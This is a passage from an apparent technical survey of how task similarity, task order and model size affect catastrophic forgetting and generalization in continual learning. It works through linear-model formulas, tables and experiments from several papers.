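Lin and colleagues cover the case where each task has more examples than the model has weights, with n at least p + 2. Each task's data then determines all the weights, so the model retains nothing from earlier tasks. Without noise, the weights after each task equal that task's solution. In the example with equal similarity, every other task would then have an error of 2(1 − ρ), whether or not the model had learned it.

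### Limits of the model

The formulas give errors only for fresh examples. They don't apply to an old task's training examples, because the weights depend on those examples and the calculation requires the two to be independent. The formulas also give averages over random training sets, so the error in a single run may differ.

It is essential that the model fits each task exactly with the smallest possible change to its weights. Hellkvist and colleagues give an example with 15 training examples per task, 40 weights, no noise and one solution shared by all tasks. When one computer updates all the weights, training on each task multiplies the expected error by 0.625. If two computers update 20 weights each, the model still fits every example exactly, but the total change to the weights is no longer the smallest possible. Training on each task then multiplies the expected error by 1.375, so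 the error grows without limit even though the tasks share a solution.

Fitting the data exactly also increases error when tasks differ or targets are noisy. In the example with equal similarity, the error on an unseen task approaches 2(1 − ρ) in a long sequence. If the weights were at the mean of many such solutions, the error would be only about 1 − ρ. A penalty on changes to the weights can bring them close to that mean. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, proved this for solutions drawn at random around a common mean, if the penalty is strong and the sequence is long enough. Their general formula reduces to Lin and colleagues' when the penalty approaches zero and n and p are large.

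The best fixed penalty grows roughly in proportion to T/ln T. Without a penalty, the noise term never falls to zero. In one of Karpel and colleagues' experiments, with 30 examples per task, 50 weights and a noise variance of 1, this term would add about 2.6 to the error in the long run.

Another way to limit each update is to stop training early. In *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel and Soudry (2026) derived an exact formula for gradient descent with a fixed number of steps per task, again for large n and p. It replaces r with two factors, one for the average change in the weights and one for the average squared change. In exact fitting, the two factors are equal because each direction is either fully corrected or left alone. For solutions drawn around a common mean, the best step size shrinks roughly as ln T/T,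 so the best step size for 1,000 tasks is about 0.03 times the best for 10. With that step size, early stopping does nearly as well as the best penalty.

The assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions is unrealistic for most data. In images, for example, neighboring pixels tend to be alike. Karpel and colleagues tested their penalty rule on handwritten digits, with both a linear model and a small neural network. The best penalty grew with the number of tasks roughly as predicted, but its exact value did not match the theory. It matched much better when they transformed the inputs to remove correlations.

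When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the squared distance between weights also no longer equals the error, because mistakes matter more in the directions with more variation. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (Zhao, Su and Yang, 2025) derives exact limits for tasks that share one solution but have different patterns of input variation, provided those patterns have the same main axes. Tasks in this model can have different errors despite sharing a solution. In the simpler model, tasks with identical solutions always have the same expected error, seen or unseen, so similarity in inputs plays no role.

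Exact formulas are also harder to obtain for other training methods. For online gradient descent, in which the model uses each example once, Cao and colleagues derived only an upper limit on the squared distance. Their limit multiplies the distance between the two tasks' solutions by more than 2, whereas the exact formula here multiplies it by 1 − r, which is always less than 1. Their limit is enough to identify conditions that keep the error low, but not to calculate expected errors like those in the tables above.

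Lin and colleagues' model also leaves out joint training and replay. *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (2024) extends exact calculations for linear models to both. All these models use fixed input features, whereas a deep network also learns its features. The learned features may help with unseen tasks in ways that the distance between solutions does not capture.

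## How the distance between solutions changes each measure

In the linear model, the inputs of every task come from the same distribution, so two noise-free tasks can differ only in their correct weights, or solutions. Two tasks are similar when their solutions are close together. The formulas from the previous section give the change in each measure when two solutions move apart while their lengths and all the other distances stay the same.

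The final average error always rises. The squared distance between the solutions of tasks i and k enters it with the coefficient

$$\frac{1-r}{T}\left(r^{T-i}+r^{T-k}\right),$$

which is positive for every pair of tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that generalization error falls as tasks become more similar, and under these conditions the formula leaves no exceptions.

Forgetting behaves the same way when there are only two tasks. If both solutions have length 1, their squared distance is D and there is no noise, the formula simplifies to

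$$\mathbb{E}[F_2]=(1-r)(D-r).$$

Forgetting is negative when D is less than r. With r = 0.5, this requires the inner product of the solutions to exceed 0.75. Learning task 1 reduces the error on the unseen task 2 when the inner product exceeds 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75, learning task 1 therefore improves the model on task 2, but then learning task 2 makes it worse at task 1.

*Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Karakida and Akaho, 2021) reports a similar asymmetry in extremely wide networks, which behave during training like linear models with fixed features. Training on the first task helped with the second only if the two correct functions were similar enough. They had to be much more similar for training on the second task to improve performance on the first, and even a slight difference could make the network worse at the first task.

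### More forgetting with more similar tasks

With four tasks, the squared distance between the solutions of tasks 1 and 2 enters the sum of the drops with the coefficient

$$c_{1,2}=(1-r)\,r\,(r^2+r-1).$$

This is negative when r is below about 0.618. Moving the two solutions apart then reduces forgetting, even though it raises the final error.

In this example, r = 0.5 and each solution has length 1. Tasks 3 and 4 share one solution, which is at right angles to those of tasks 1 and 2. The table compares the case where tasks 1 and 2 have the same solution with the case where their solutions are at right angles to each other.

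| Expected error | Tasks 1 and 2 identical | Tasks 1 and 2 at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, just learned | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Task 1, final | 1.563 | 1.813 |
| Task 2, just learned | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Task 2, final | 1.563 | 1.688 |
| Final average over all four tasks | 1.000 | 1.094 |
| Forgetting | 0.646 | 0.604 |

In the second case, the model ends up worse at tasks 1 and 2 and no better at the others, yet its measured forgetting is lower. Forgetting on task 2 is measured against the model's error just after it learns that task. A dissimilar first task leaves the weights far from task 2's solution, and training on task 2 corrects only half of the expected error. The error on task 2 is therefore 0.50 higher just after the model learns it, but only 0.125 higher at the end, because later training overwrites most of the difference. This reduces forgetting on task 2 by 0.375, more than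 the 0.25 increase on task 1.

Lin and colleagues instead suggest that dissimilar early tasks let the model explore more features, which makes later learning easier. That may happen in deep networks, but it can't explain the result in a linear model, because the model's features are fixed and its final errors rise.

Lin and colleagues also state that $c_{1,2}$ is negative for four tasks, without giving any condition on r. With 50 examples per task, the condition r < 0.618 holds only if the model has at most 130 weights. A model with 500 weights has r = 0.9, and changing the solutions to tasks 1 and 2 from identical to at right angles then raises forgetting by 0.043. Their statement is therefore wrong for heavily overparameterized models, which they use as a guide to deep networks.

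The value of r below which the coefficient is negative depends on the number of tasks. With three tasks the coefficient is never negative. With five it is negative for r below 0.755, and with ten for r below about 0.91, which with 50 examples means fewer than roughly 565 weights. A greater distance to the last task always increases forgetting, because its coefficient is 1 − r.

The distance between the solutions to tasks 1 and 2 has a much larger effect earlier in the sequence. In the example, seen-task error after the second task is 0.25 if the two solutions are identical and 1.00 if they are at right angles. The error on the two unseen tasks is 1.75 in both cases.

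### Handwritten digits with two and four tasks

Lin and colleagues tested these predictions on a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. In each task, the network decided whether a handwritten digit belonged to a certain set. It trained on 200 images per task for 600 passes. They measured squared error on 1,000 test images and averaged it over three random seeds. They controlled the similarity between tasks through shared classes, the number of digits that two sets had in common.

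With two tasks, the first set was always the digits 0 to 4, while the second ranged from 5 to 9 (no overlap) to 0 to 4 (full overlap). Forgetting and generalization error both fell as the overlap grew. With no overlap, task 2 reversed every correct answer from task 1, so it trained the network to get task 1 wrong. Lin and colleagues compare this case to solutions with a negative inner product.

In the four-task experiments, only the digits in task 2 varied. In one version, task 1 was to recognize 0, 1 and 2, and tasks 3 and 4 were both to recognize 7, 8 and 9. The set for task 2 moved from 3, 4 and 5 to 0, 1 and 2. Forgetting increased as tasks 1 and 2 shared more digits, both in this version and in two others with different digits.

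The linear model predicts this pattern for small r. But the network had far more weights than training images, so r should be close to 1 if it depends on a simple count of weights, and the formula then predicts the opposite. The network may have used far fewer independent directions than it had weights, or the agreement may have another cause. Lin and colleagues report only forgetting for the four-task runs. The final error would show whether the network with similar early tasks ended up worse or had only started from better reference scores, as in the linear example.

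*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared many pairs of tasks for agents that learn from rewards and found no statistically significant independent effect of task similarity on forgetting overall. In two of the comparisons, however, forgetting was high for the most similar tasks and fell by about half for slightly less similar ones.

### Longer sequences of tasks that share weights

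Hellkvist and colleagues varied similarity by letting all tasks share some of their correct weights and drawing the rest independently for each task. If the tasks share a fraction ρ of the weights, the expected inner product of two solutions of length 1 is ρ. The model had 1,024 weights, and each task had 2,048 examples, with a noise variance of 0.01. They split the weights among several computers, each of which updated its share once per task.

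Adding tasks raised the generalization error when the tasks shared few weights and lowered it when they shared many. The values below come from the researchers' formula, which closely matched their simulations.

| Computers | Shared weights | Error with one task | Error with 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 4 | all | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 16 | none | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 16 | all | 0.89 | 0.14 |

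The algorithm divides each computer's correction by the number of computers. With this much data, four computers move the weights about a quarter of the way to the new task's solution, and 16 move them about a sixteenth of the way. The weights therefore become an average of recent solutions. Each task brings this average closer to the solutions if they are similar. If they differ, the average fits none of them well, though smaller steps prevent the latest task from dominating.

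The number of computers also determines how similar tasks must be for a longer sequence to help. By the same formula, with four computers, 16 tasks give a lower error than one task if the tasks share more than about 46% of their weights. With 16 computers, the threshold falls to about 10%.

With one task, the average includes only the task the model has just learned, while with 16 it also includes 15 older ones. So a higher average for the longer sequence does not necessarily mean that the model became worse at the first task.

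### When identical tasks make the model worse

Even when all tasks have the same solution, and the distance between solutions is therefore zero, the error can grow with every task. In the previous section's example, with 15 examples per task and 40 weights split between two computers, the error grew by a factor of 1.375 per task. Hellkvist and colleagues point out that with ten computers and the same data, the factor is 0.846 and the error approaches zero.

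Each of the two computers has 20 weights for 15 examples and computes a correction for the whole error using only its own inputs. Because the number of weights is so close to the number of examples, the correction can require very large changes to the weights. These changes fit the training examples but add large errors on fresh ones. Each of the ten computers has only four weights for 15 examples, which keeps its changes small. The guarantee for ten computers applies to a single update per task, so the ten-computer model does not fit each task exactly.

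More data can also turn a falling error into a rising one. With two computers and one update per task, the error approaches zero when each task has at most 12 examples or at least 28, but grows when each has 13 to 27.

A single computer avoids this problem, but noise can still raise the error. In Lin and colleagues' model, when all tasks have the same solution, the error starts at the squared length of that solution and moves toward pσ²/(p − n − 1). With 50 examples (n), 100 weights (p) and a solution of length 1, the error rises from task to task if the noise variance (σ²) is above 0.49.

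Karakida and Akaho identified another cause, which requires neither noise nor several computers. They showed that when a very wide network learns the same function from several datasets in turn, its error falls with each dataset if they are all the same size, but can rise if their sizes are very different. They also observed both effects in ordinary training, including with ResNet-18, an image network.

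Their formula suggests why. It splits the error into components, some of which take more data to learn than others. Training on a second dataset multiplies component i of the remaining error by

$$\frac{q_i^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $q_i$ is roughly the fraction of that component that would remain unlearned after training on the second dataset alone, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the dataset's size. After a large first dataset, most of the remaining error is in components that are hard to learn. The network learns almost nothing about them from a small second dataset, so $q_i$ is close to 1 and the factor is greater than 1.

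In Lin and colleagues' model, inputs vary equally in all directions, which makes all components equally hard to learn. $q_i$ then equals r and γ equals 1 − r, so the factor is exactly r. The error in that model therefore falls no matter how small the second dataset is.

### Task order and the choice of measure

The coefficient on each distance depends on the order of the tasks. For forgetting, it is smallest when the two tasks come early and close together. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend placing dissimilar tasks next to each other near the start.

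This has been proved for some special cases. In one, all the tasks are identical except for a single outlier, which has a different solution. Forgetting is lowest when the outlier comes somewhere from second place to the middle of the sequence, depending on r, while the final error is always lowest when it comes first. The next table gives both measures for six tasks with r = 0.5, no noise, and an outlier whose solution is at right angles to that of the other tasks.

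| Position of the outlier | Forgetting | Final average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.365 |
| 2 | −0.022 | 0.385 |
| 3 | −0.009 | 0.427 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.510 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.677 |
| 6 | 0.822 | 1.010 |

Final error and forgetting are both much lower when the model learns the outlier early. Learning it first gives the lowest final error but more forgetting than learning it second or third, again because of the reference scores. When the outlier comes second, the model does worse on the third task just after learning that task, so later training has more to improve.

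In another special case, half the tasks have solution A and half have solution B. Lin and colleagues prove that alternating between A and B minimizes forgetting for four or six tasks, and suggest that alternation preserves both kinds of task by practicing them regularly. They also note that order has no effect on the final error in this case. For four tasks with r = 0.5 and A and B at right angles, the results are:

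| Order | Average error just before learning | Average error just after learning | Forgetting | Final average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 1.031 | 0.516 | 0.646 | 1.000 |
| A, B, B, A | 1.219 | 0.609 | 0.521 | 1.000 |
| A, B, A, B | 1.281 | 0.641 | 0.479 | 1.000 |

All three final models are equally good on average, so alternation gives no advantage by the end. It reduces forgetting only because the model learns each task less well to begin with.

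Experiments with handwritten digits agreed with the predictions about forgetting. With one outlier among six tasks, forgetting was always lowest when the outlier came in the first half of the sequence. With two kinds of task, there were six possible orders, and one of the two alternating orders always had the least forgetting.

### Evidence for keeping similar tasks together

Cao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in October 2026. They trained small networks on six tasks. Two of the tasks shared the same classes or the same shuffling of pixels but used different images. One of these two always came first in the sequence, and the other came second, fourth or sixth. The networks saw each of the 2,000 examples per task once. The table gives final accuracy and backward transfer in percent, averaged over five runs.

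| Place of the second similar task | Shuffled digits: accuracy | Shuffled digits: backward transfer | Split CIFAR-100: accuracy | Split CIFAR-100: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.42 | 5.86 | 23.59 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 74.24 | 5.78 | 23.24 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 73.62 | 5.28 | 21.74 | −0.49 |

Forgetting and the final score were both best when the similar tasks were next to each other. Lin and colleagues' linear model gives the opposite result in an example with r = 0.5 and six tasks, where two are identical and the other four are at right angles to each other and to the identical pair. Moving the second identical task from second place to last lowers forgetting from 1.07 to 0.78 and the final error from 1.64 to 1.48. Because the results conflict on both measures, the choice of measure can't explain the disagreement.

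The amount of training is a more likely explanation. In the linear model, training fits every task exactly. But Cao and colleagues used batches of 128 examples, so their networks received only about 16 updates per task. Backward transfer was positive in five of the six cases, so accuracy on old tasks was still improving on average. Two similar tasks in a row may have given the networks more initial training on what was effectively one problem.

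Backward transfer is also harder to compare across these task orders because its average leaves out the last task. The average includes both similar tasks when the later one is trained second or fourth, but only the earlier one when the later one is trained sixth. Final accuracy doesn't have this problem, since it always covers all six tasks.

Cao and colleagues' theory doesn't settle whether similar tasks should be spaced apart, because it gives only an upper bound on forgetting. Like Lin and colleagues, they define forgetting as the change in squared distance to the old solutions. Their bound depends on a factor q, which shrinks as the number of examples per task grows. The terms for the distances between tasks favor spacing similar tasks apart if q is below 1, which agrees with Lin and colleagues, but favor keeping them together if q is above 1. The researchers acknowledge that the preference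 for keeping similar tasks together comes from their particular bound and is not a property of the training method. For their other, more general class of losses, the distance terms always favor keeping similar tasks together, but that result also concerns only an upper bound.

The two approaches do agree about the last task. In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues made the last task less and less like the first, and both accuracy and backward transfer worsened. With shuffled digits, backward transfer fell from 0.64 to −5.46. Lin and colleagues' formula also predicts this, since greater distances to the last task always increase both forgetting and the final error.

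### Orders based on differences in inputs

Two papers from 2025 favor learning dissimilar tasks one after another, but they mean a different kind of dissimilarity. In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) vary how much the tasks' inputs overlap and measure the final error over all tasks. They recommend ordering tasks from least to most typical and placing dissimilar tasks next to each other. Both rules improved final performance in experiments on three image datasets. In their linear model, however, putting the least typical tasks first did not reliably help when the tasks were only weakly similar on average.

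The first rule matches Lin and colleagues' result that an outlier should come first to minimize the final error. The second goes beyond their model, in which the final error depends on each task's place in the sequence but not on which tasks are neighbors. When inputs overlap to different degrees, which tasks are neighbors also affects the final error.

*What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) reports that Nguyen and colleagues add up the distances between consecutive tasks in an order, call the sum sequential heterogeneity, and relate it to error rates. In 2022, Bell and Lawrence found that orders with a large sum often did better than orders with a small one, the opposite of what they had expected. Tsipory and colleagues caution that those differences were not always statistically significant.

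Tsipory and colleagues study greedy orders, which extend this idea by choosing each task according to the model's current weights. All their tasks can share one solution, so the distance between solutions can be zero for every pair. The set of weights that fits each task still differs, because it depends on the task's inputs. Fitting a task reduces the squared distance from the weights to the shared solution by the square of the distance the weights move, which is why the next task chosen is the one that moves them farthest.

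If each task's data leave only one direction undetermined, the average training loss after a single greedy pass through T tasks is at most 1/(eT), or about 0.004 for 100 tasks, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Tsipory and colleagues built collections of tasks without this property to make a single greedy pass fail, and on these the loss stays near ⅛ or higher. Large movements early on don't prevent later tasks from undoing what the model has learned. Switching to a random order once the movements become small restores the guarantees for random orders. In experiments, this hybrid did better than a random order but worse than a purely greedy one.

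Tsipory and colleagues also explain why some studies prefer to place similar tasks next to each other. Several of these studies trained a separate model for each task, so only the benefit from one task to the next mattered, not forgetting. Scoring a single model on each task just before training on it also favors this ordering, because training on a similar task usually leaves less error on the next one. In the example with solutions A and B, this error is lowest for the order A, A, B, B, which has the most forgetting of the three orders.

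## Similar inputs, similar solutions and the worst case in between

In Lin and colleagues' linear model with two tasks, forgetting rises steadily as the tasks' correct solutions get farther apart. Several other studies found instead that a model forgets most when the second task is moderately similar to the first, and less when the two are nearly identical or unrelated.

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found this pattern through two experiments with seemingly contradictory results. Both used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one, a network learned to distinguish two animals or two objects, such as ships and trucks, and then learned another pair. It forgot less when the new pair was of the same kind as the old one. In the other, the network first learned four classes, two of animals and two of objects, and then trained on only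 two new classes, either both animals or both objects. This time it forgot more about the old classes that resembled the new ones than about the other old classes.

The researchers' explanation is that similarity depends on the network's internal features as well as on the images. Separating ships from trucks doesn't require different features for animals and objects, so after learning only that task, the network's features overlap with those used for any new pair of classes, and the less similar pair causes more forgetting. After learning all four classes, the network has distinct features for animals and objects, so training on one kind affects the other less. Adding a third category of miscellaneous images to a two-class first task also reduced forgetting, probably because it led the network to develop such distinctions.

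To vary task similarity gradually, Ramasesh and colleagues blended each training image of the new task with one from the old task, and blended their labels in the same proportion. With none of the new task in the blend, the network repeated the old task. Forgetting was worst at intermediate proportions. But blending changes the inputs and the correct answers together, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

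The network's last layers changed most during the second task, so the researchers modeled the rest of the network as a fixed set of features g and let only the final layer learn. A training step on the new task then changes the output for an old example x by

$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')},\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x').$$

The sum runs over the new examples x′, η is the learning rate and L is the loss. Each term multiplies the overlap between old and new features by the correction needed on the new example, so forgetting requires both. The old outputs barely change when the tasks are unrelated, because the overlap is close to zero. If the tasks are identical, the overlap is large, but the remaining corrections are small and also help with the old task.

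### The peak at 45 degrees

Evron and colleagues calculated the peak exactly for linear models whose tasks share a solution. The simplest case has two weights and one training example per task, with inputs x₁ and x₂ of length 1 separated by an angle θ.

After task 1, the model fits x₁ exactly, so the difference between its weights and the shared solution is at right angles to x₁. If that difference has length d, the model's error on x₂ is d sin θ. Training on task 2 removes this error by moving the weights along x₂, which changes the output for x₁ by cos θ times as much. The loss on task 1 is therefore

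$$d^2\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta=\frac{d^2}{4}\sin^2(2\theta).$$

The loss is zero when θ is 0° or 90° and highest at 45°. In the earlier two-weight example, cos θ = 0.6 and d = 1, so the formula gives 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 0.23, the same loss as before.

Evron and colleagues scale the problem so that d is at most 1, which gives task 1 a maximum loss of 1/4. Their measure of forgetting is half as large because it averages over both tasks. It equals ½ cos²θ sin²θ, with a maximum of 1/8.

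When tasks have more examples, a set of principal angles describes how the two groups of inputs lie relative to each other. Evron and colleagues prove that a model forgets nothing, whatever the shared solution, if and only if all these angles are 0° or 90°.

The worst angle also depends on when the model is tested. If the two tasks alternate, forgetting after k fits is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(\cos^2\theta\right)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta$$

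for a single angle. After ten fits, the worst angle is about 18°, where the limit is 0.019. At 45° it is only 0.0005. Nearly aligned tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each further fit corrects little of the remaining error.

Measuring error on fresh data instead of training data can remove the peak. If fresh inputs vary equally in all directions, training on task 2 reduces the expected error on task 1 from d² to d² cos²θ, so the improvement is greatest when θ is 90°.

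### Separating inputs from readouts

Evron and colleagues vary only the inputs, and Lin and colleagues vary only the solutions. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (Hiratani, 2024) varies both in one linear model. Each example starts from a few hidden variables s. Task 1 turns them into inputs A₁s and targets B₁s, and task 2 turns them into inputs A₂s and targets B₂s. The similarity of the inputs is the correlation $\rho_a$ between A₁ and A₂. The similarity of the readouts, the rules that map hidden variables to targets, is the correlation $\rho_b$ between B₁ and B₂.

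The model has far more inputs than there are hidden variables and trains on unlimited data, so all errors are errors on fresh examples. An untrained model has an error of 1. When the model has learned only task 1 and receives inputs from task 2, its output is on average $\rho_aB_1s$, whereas the target is $B_2s$. Its expected error on the unseen task is therefore

$$E_2=1-2\rho_a\rho_b+\rho_a^2.$$

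Training on task 2 removes this error, and a fraction $\rho_a$ of the correction carries over to the inputs of task 1. The error there rises from zero to

$$E_1=\rho_a^2\,E_2.$$

So forgetting is again the product of an overlap and a correction, and the correction is the model's error on task 2 just before training on it. Hiratani reports the results as transfer, 1 − E₂, and retention, 1 − E₁. Both are measured relative to the untrained model, so a negative value means the model does worse than it did before any training.

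| Input similarity | Readout similarity | Error on task 2 before learning it | Error on task 1 after task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last row is the worst case for both measures. Because the inputs are familiar, the model produces full-sized outputs, but they follow the wrong rule. After task 1, seen-task error is zero in every row, while all-task error (half of E₂) ranges from 0 to 1.

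More similar readouts always reduce forgetting in this model, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' result for two tasks. By Hiratani's formula, forgetting rises and then falls as inputs become more similar only when the readout similarity $\rho_b$ is above about 0.94, and below that it keeps rising. Even with identical readouts, the peak is 0.0625, compared with an error of 2 for familiar inputs with unrelated readouts.

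Hiratani tested the predictions on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer. Shuffling some pixels changed the inputs, and the targets were random combinations of four binary variables that encoded the digit. With the same inputs but unrelated readouts, test error on each task was higher than an untrained network's. With fully shuffled inputs and the same readouts, the network retained task 1 well but transferred nothing. When the readouts were nearly identical, retention was lowest at an intermediate input similarity, as predicted, but this dip disappeared after long training.

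Many benchmarks create new tasks by shuffling pixels, and Hiratani points out that this kind of difference between tasks is relatively harmless. A method that does well on these benchmarks may still do poorly when familiar inputs need new answers.

Measuring only retention can also favor a method that reduces transfer. One method Hiratani analyzed switches off a random set of input units for each task. If a fraction α stays on, the effective input similarity falls from $\rho_a$ to $\alpha\rho_a$. As α approaches zero, retention approaches its maximum, but the benefit to task 2 falls to zero. Average transfer across all combinations of similarity is highest when three-quarters of the units stay on.

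Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, had already separated the two kinds of similarity in a linear model, also measuring error on fresh data. They found the least forgetting when the tasks used different inputs but similar rules. The error on task 1 often rose sharply early in training on task 2 and then partly fell again, so the amount of forgetting measured depends on how long training on task 2 lasts.

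In their model, some input components are active in both tasks and others in only one. Evron and colleagues note that these assumptions imply no forgetting when the tasks share a rule, because every principal angle is 0° or 90°. Two tasks can therefore share half of their active inputs without the interference that a 45° angle would cause.

### Random rotations and the size of the model

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) show in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* that the peak also depends on model size. They create task 2 by randomly rotating the inputs of task 1 and keeping the targets. The rotation affects a fraction α of all directions, so a higher α means less similar inputs. They derive the expected training loss on task 1 for the worst possible data.

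In an extremely large model, the result is α²(1 − α)². This is Hiratani's formula for identical readouts, with 1 − α as the input similarity, and it has the same peak of 0.0625. At the other extreme, when the model has only as many weights as independent training examples, forgetting is 2α. It rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. The general formula gives these values for large datasets:

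| Weights per independent example | Half of the directions rotated | All directions rotated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

With ten weights per example, a full rotation causes about twice as much forgetting as a half rotation. The half rotation becomes worse only at roughly 20 weights per example. Making the model larger hardly reduces forgetting from half rotations, so overparameterization alone can't eliminate forgetting.

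These results fit with the 45° peak because the angle a random rotation produces depends on the model's size. Two random directions in a plane are about 45° apart on average, but in a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to 90° apart. So a full rotation is an intermediate change in a small model and a complete one in a large model.

Goldfarb and colleagues shuffled a central square of pixels in images of handwritten digits and letters, then trained networks on them and measured test error. The larger networks, 400 units wide, forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across, or between a third and three-quarters of the image. In networks of 20 or 40 units, forgetting peaked less sharply, and full shuffling was about as harmful as partial shuffling.

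Ramasesh and colleagues found that width made little difference to forgetting, even when the number of weights varied about tenfold. But they tested width on two sets of photographs without also varying the similarity, so they couldn't have detected this interaction.

### Networks that learn their own features

The calculations so far assume fixed features. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied networks whose features change during training. Each of the two tasks has a fixed "teacher" network that supplies the correct answers, and a single "student" network learns to reproduce them. The student has two hidden units, which both tasks share, and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. Each teacher has one hidden unit, so the student has enough capacity for both tasks.

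Lee and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine V between the teachers' input weights. They call this feature similarity, but the inputs of both tasks come from the same distribution. In the terms used here, V is therefore a similarity of correct solutions. Training uses every example once, so there is no difference between training error and error on fresh data. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors on the two tasks, training switches to task 2 at time s, and t is the time since the switch, the measures are

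$$\text{forgetting}=\varepsilon_1(s+t)-\varepsilon_1(s),\qquad \text{transfer}=\varepsilon_2(s)-\varepsilon_2(s+t).$$

"Transfer" here is the progress on task 2 since training on it began, so it would be positive even if task 1 had contributed nothing. The researchers considered a more direct measure of forward transfer, comparing the student with one trained only on task 2, but decided against it because the result would depend on further choices, such as the starting weights.

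Forgetting was greatest at intermediate V. The student forgot nothing at first and then only a little when the teachers' weights were at right angles. With identical teachers, it forgot quickly but largely recovered. This early forgetting probably occurs because the new head starts with random weights, which produce misleading corrections to the shared units. Ramasesh and colleagues reduced forgetting by training only the new head for a few passes before training the rest of the network.

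Soon after the switch to task 2, students with similar teachers improved fastest. Later, they got stuck at a constant error, and only students with nearly unrelated teachers solved the task.

In a second set of experiments with much wider networks, Lee and colleagues also varied the similarity of the teachers' output weights, or readouts. During task 2, peak forgetting was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical. By the end of training, forgetting was lowest when both features and readouts were identical. For most fixed levels of feature similarity, forgetting was worst at an intermediate readout similarity, whereas in Hiratani's model more similar readouts always help. The separate heads may explain this difference, since unrelated readouts no longer have to share the same output weights.

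### Perfect memory and failed learning

Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, developed a theory for wide networks with many layers that makes no assumptions about the data. For a network with one output layer for all tasks, a simplified version of the theory gives the error on the training data of task 1 after task 2:

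$$F=2\left(\gamma_{\text{RF}}-\gamma_{\text{rule}}\right).$$

The first quantity, $\gamma_{\text{RF}}$, measures how much the features that determine the answers lie in directions common to both tasks. The second, $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$, measures how well the two rules agree in those directions. Forgetting is low if both quantities are high, because the tasks then have the same relevant features and similar rules. It is also low if both are low, because the tasks then have little in common. If the training inputs are identical, $\gamma_{\text{RF}}$ is 1 and $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$ is the correlation between the two sets of targets. In that case, unrelated targets give F = 2, the same worst case as in Hiratani's model.

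To test the formula, the researchers built tasks from photographs labeled 1, −1 or 0, and varied how many photographs the tasks shared and how many labels changed sign. Forgetting after two tasks followed the difference between the two quantities and did not depend on the overall overlap of the inputs. It also did not reliably predict forgetting in longer sequences, since some sequences with similar forgetting after two tasks had very different forgetting later.

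With a separate output layer for each task, forgetting was generally milder. But when the tasks were sufficiently dissimilar, the network retained the old tasks perfectly and completely failed to generalize on the new one. Shan and colleagues call this catastrophic anterograde interference, in which earlier learning disrupts later learning. Whether it occurs also depends on the number of training examples relative to the network's width.

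This network would get a perfect score on any measure of forgetting. Its training error would also be low, because it fits the new task's training examples and fails only on unseen ones. The failure would show up on the diagonal of a score matrix based on unseen data, or in intransigence, the gap between the network's score on a new task and that of a jointly trained model.

### Sequences of tasks inside a prompt

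A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analyze prompts that present T linear tasks one after another. Their model is a simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different places in the text. They conclude that a model forgets a task more when later tasks resemble it, and that unrelated later tasks cause little forgetting.

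Their own formula implies the opposite. With long prompts and inputs that vary equally in all directions, the layer's estimate after task t is close to the average of the correct weights of tasks 1 to t. At the end of the prompt, it is close to the average over all T tasks. Li and colleagues define forgetting as the expected squared difference between the predictions at these two points, which in this limit is

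$$F_t=\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^2\left\|\bar w_{\text{later}}-\bar w_{\text{earlier}}\right\|^2.$$

Here $\bar w_{\text{earlier}}$ is the mean of the correct weights for tasks 1 to t, and $\bar w_{\text{later}}$ is the mean for the remaining tasks. For two tasks with weights of length 1, forgetting of task 1 is 0 if the tasks are identical, 0.5 if their weights are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

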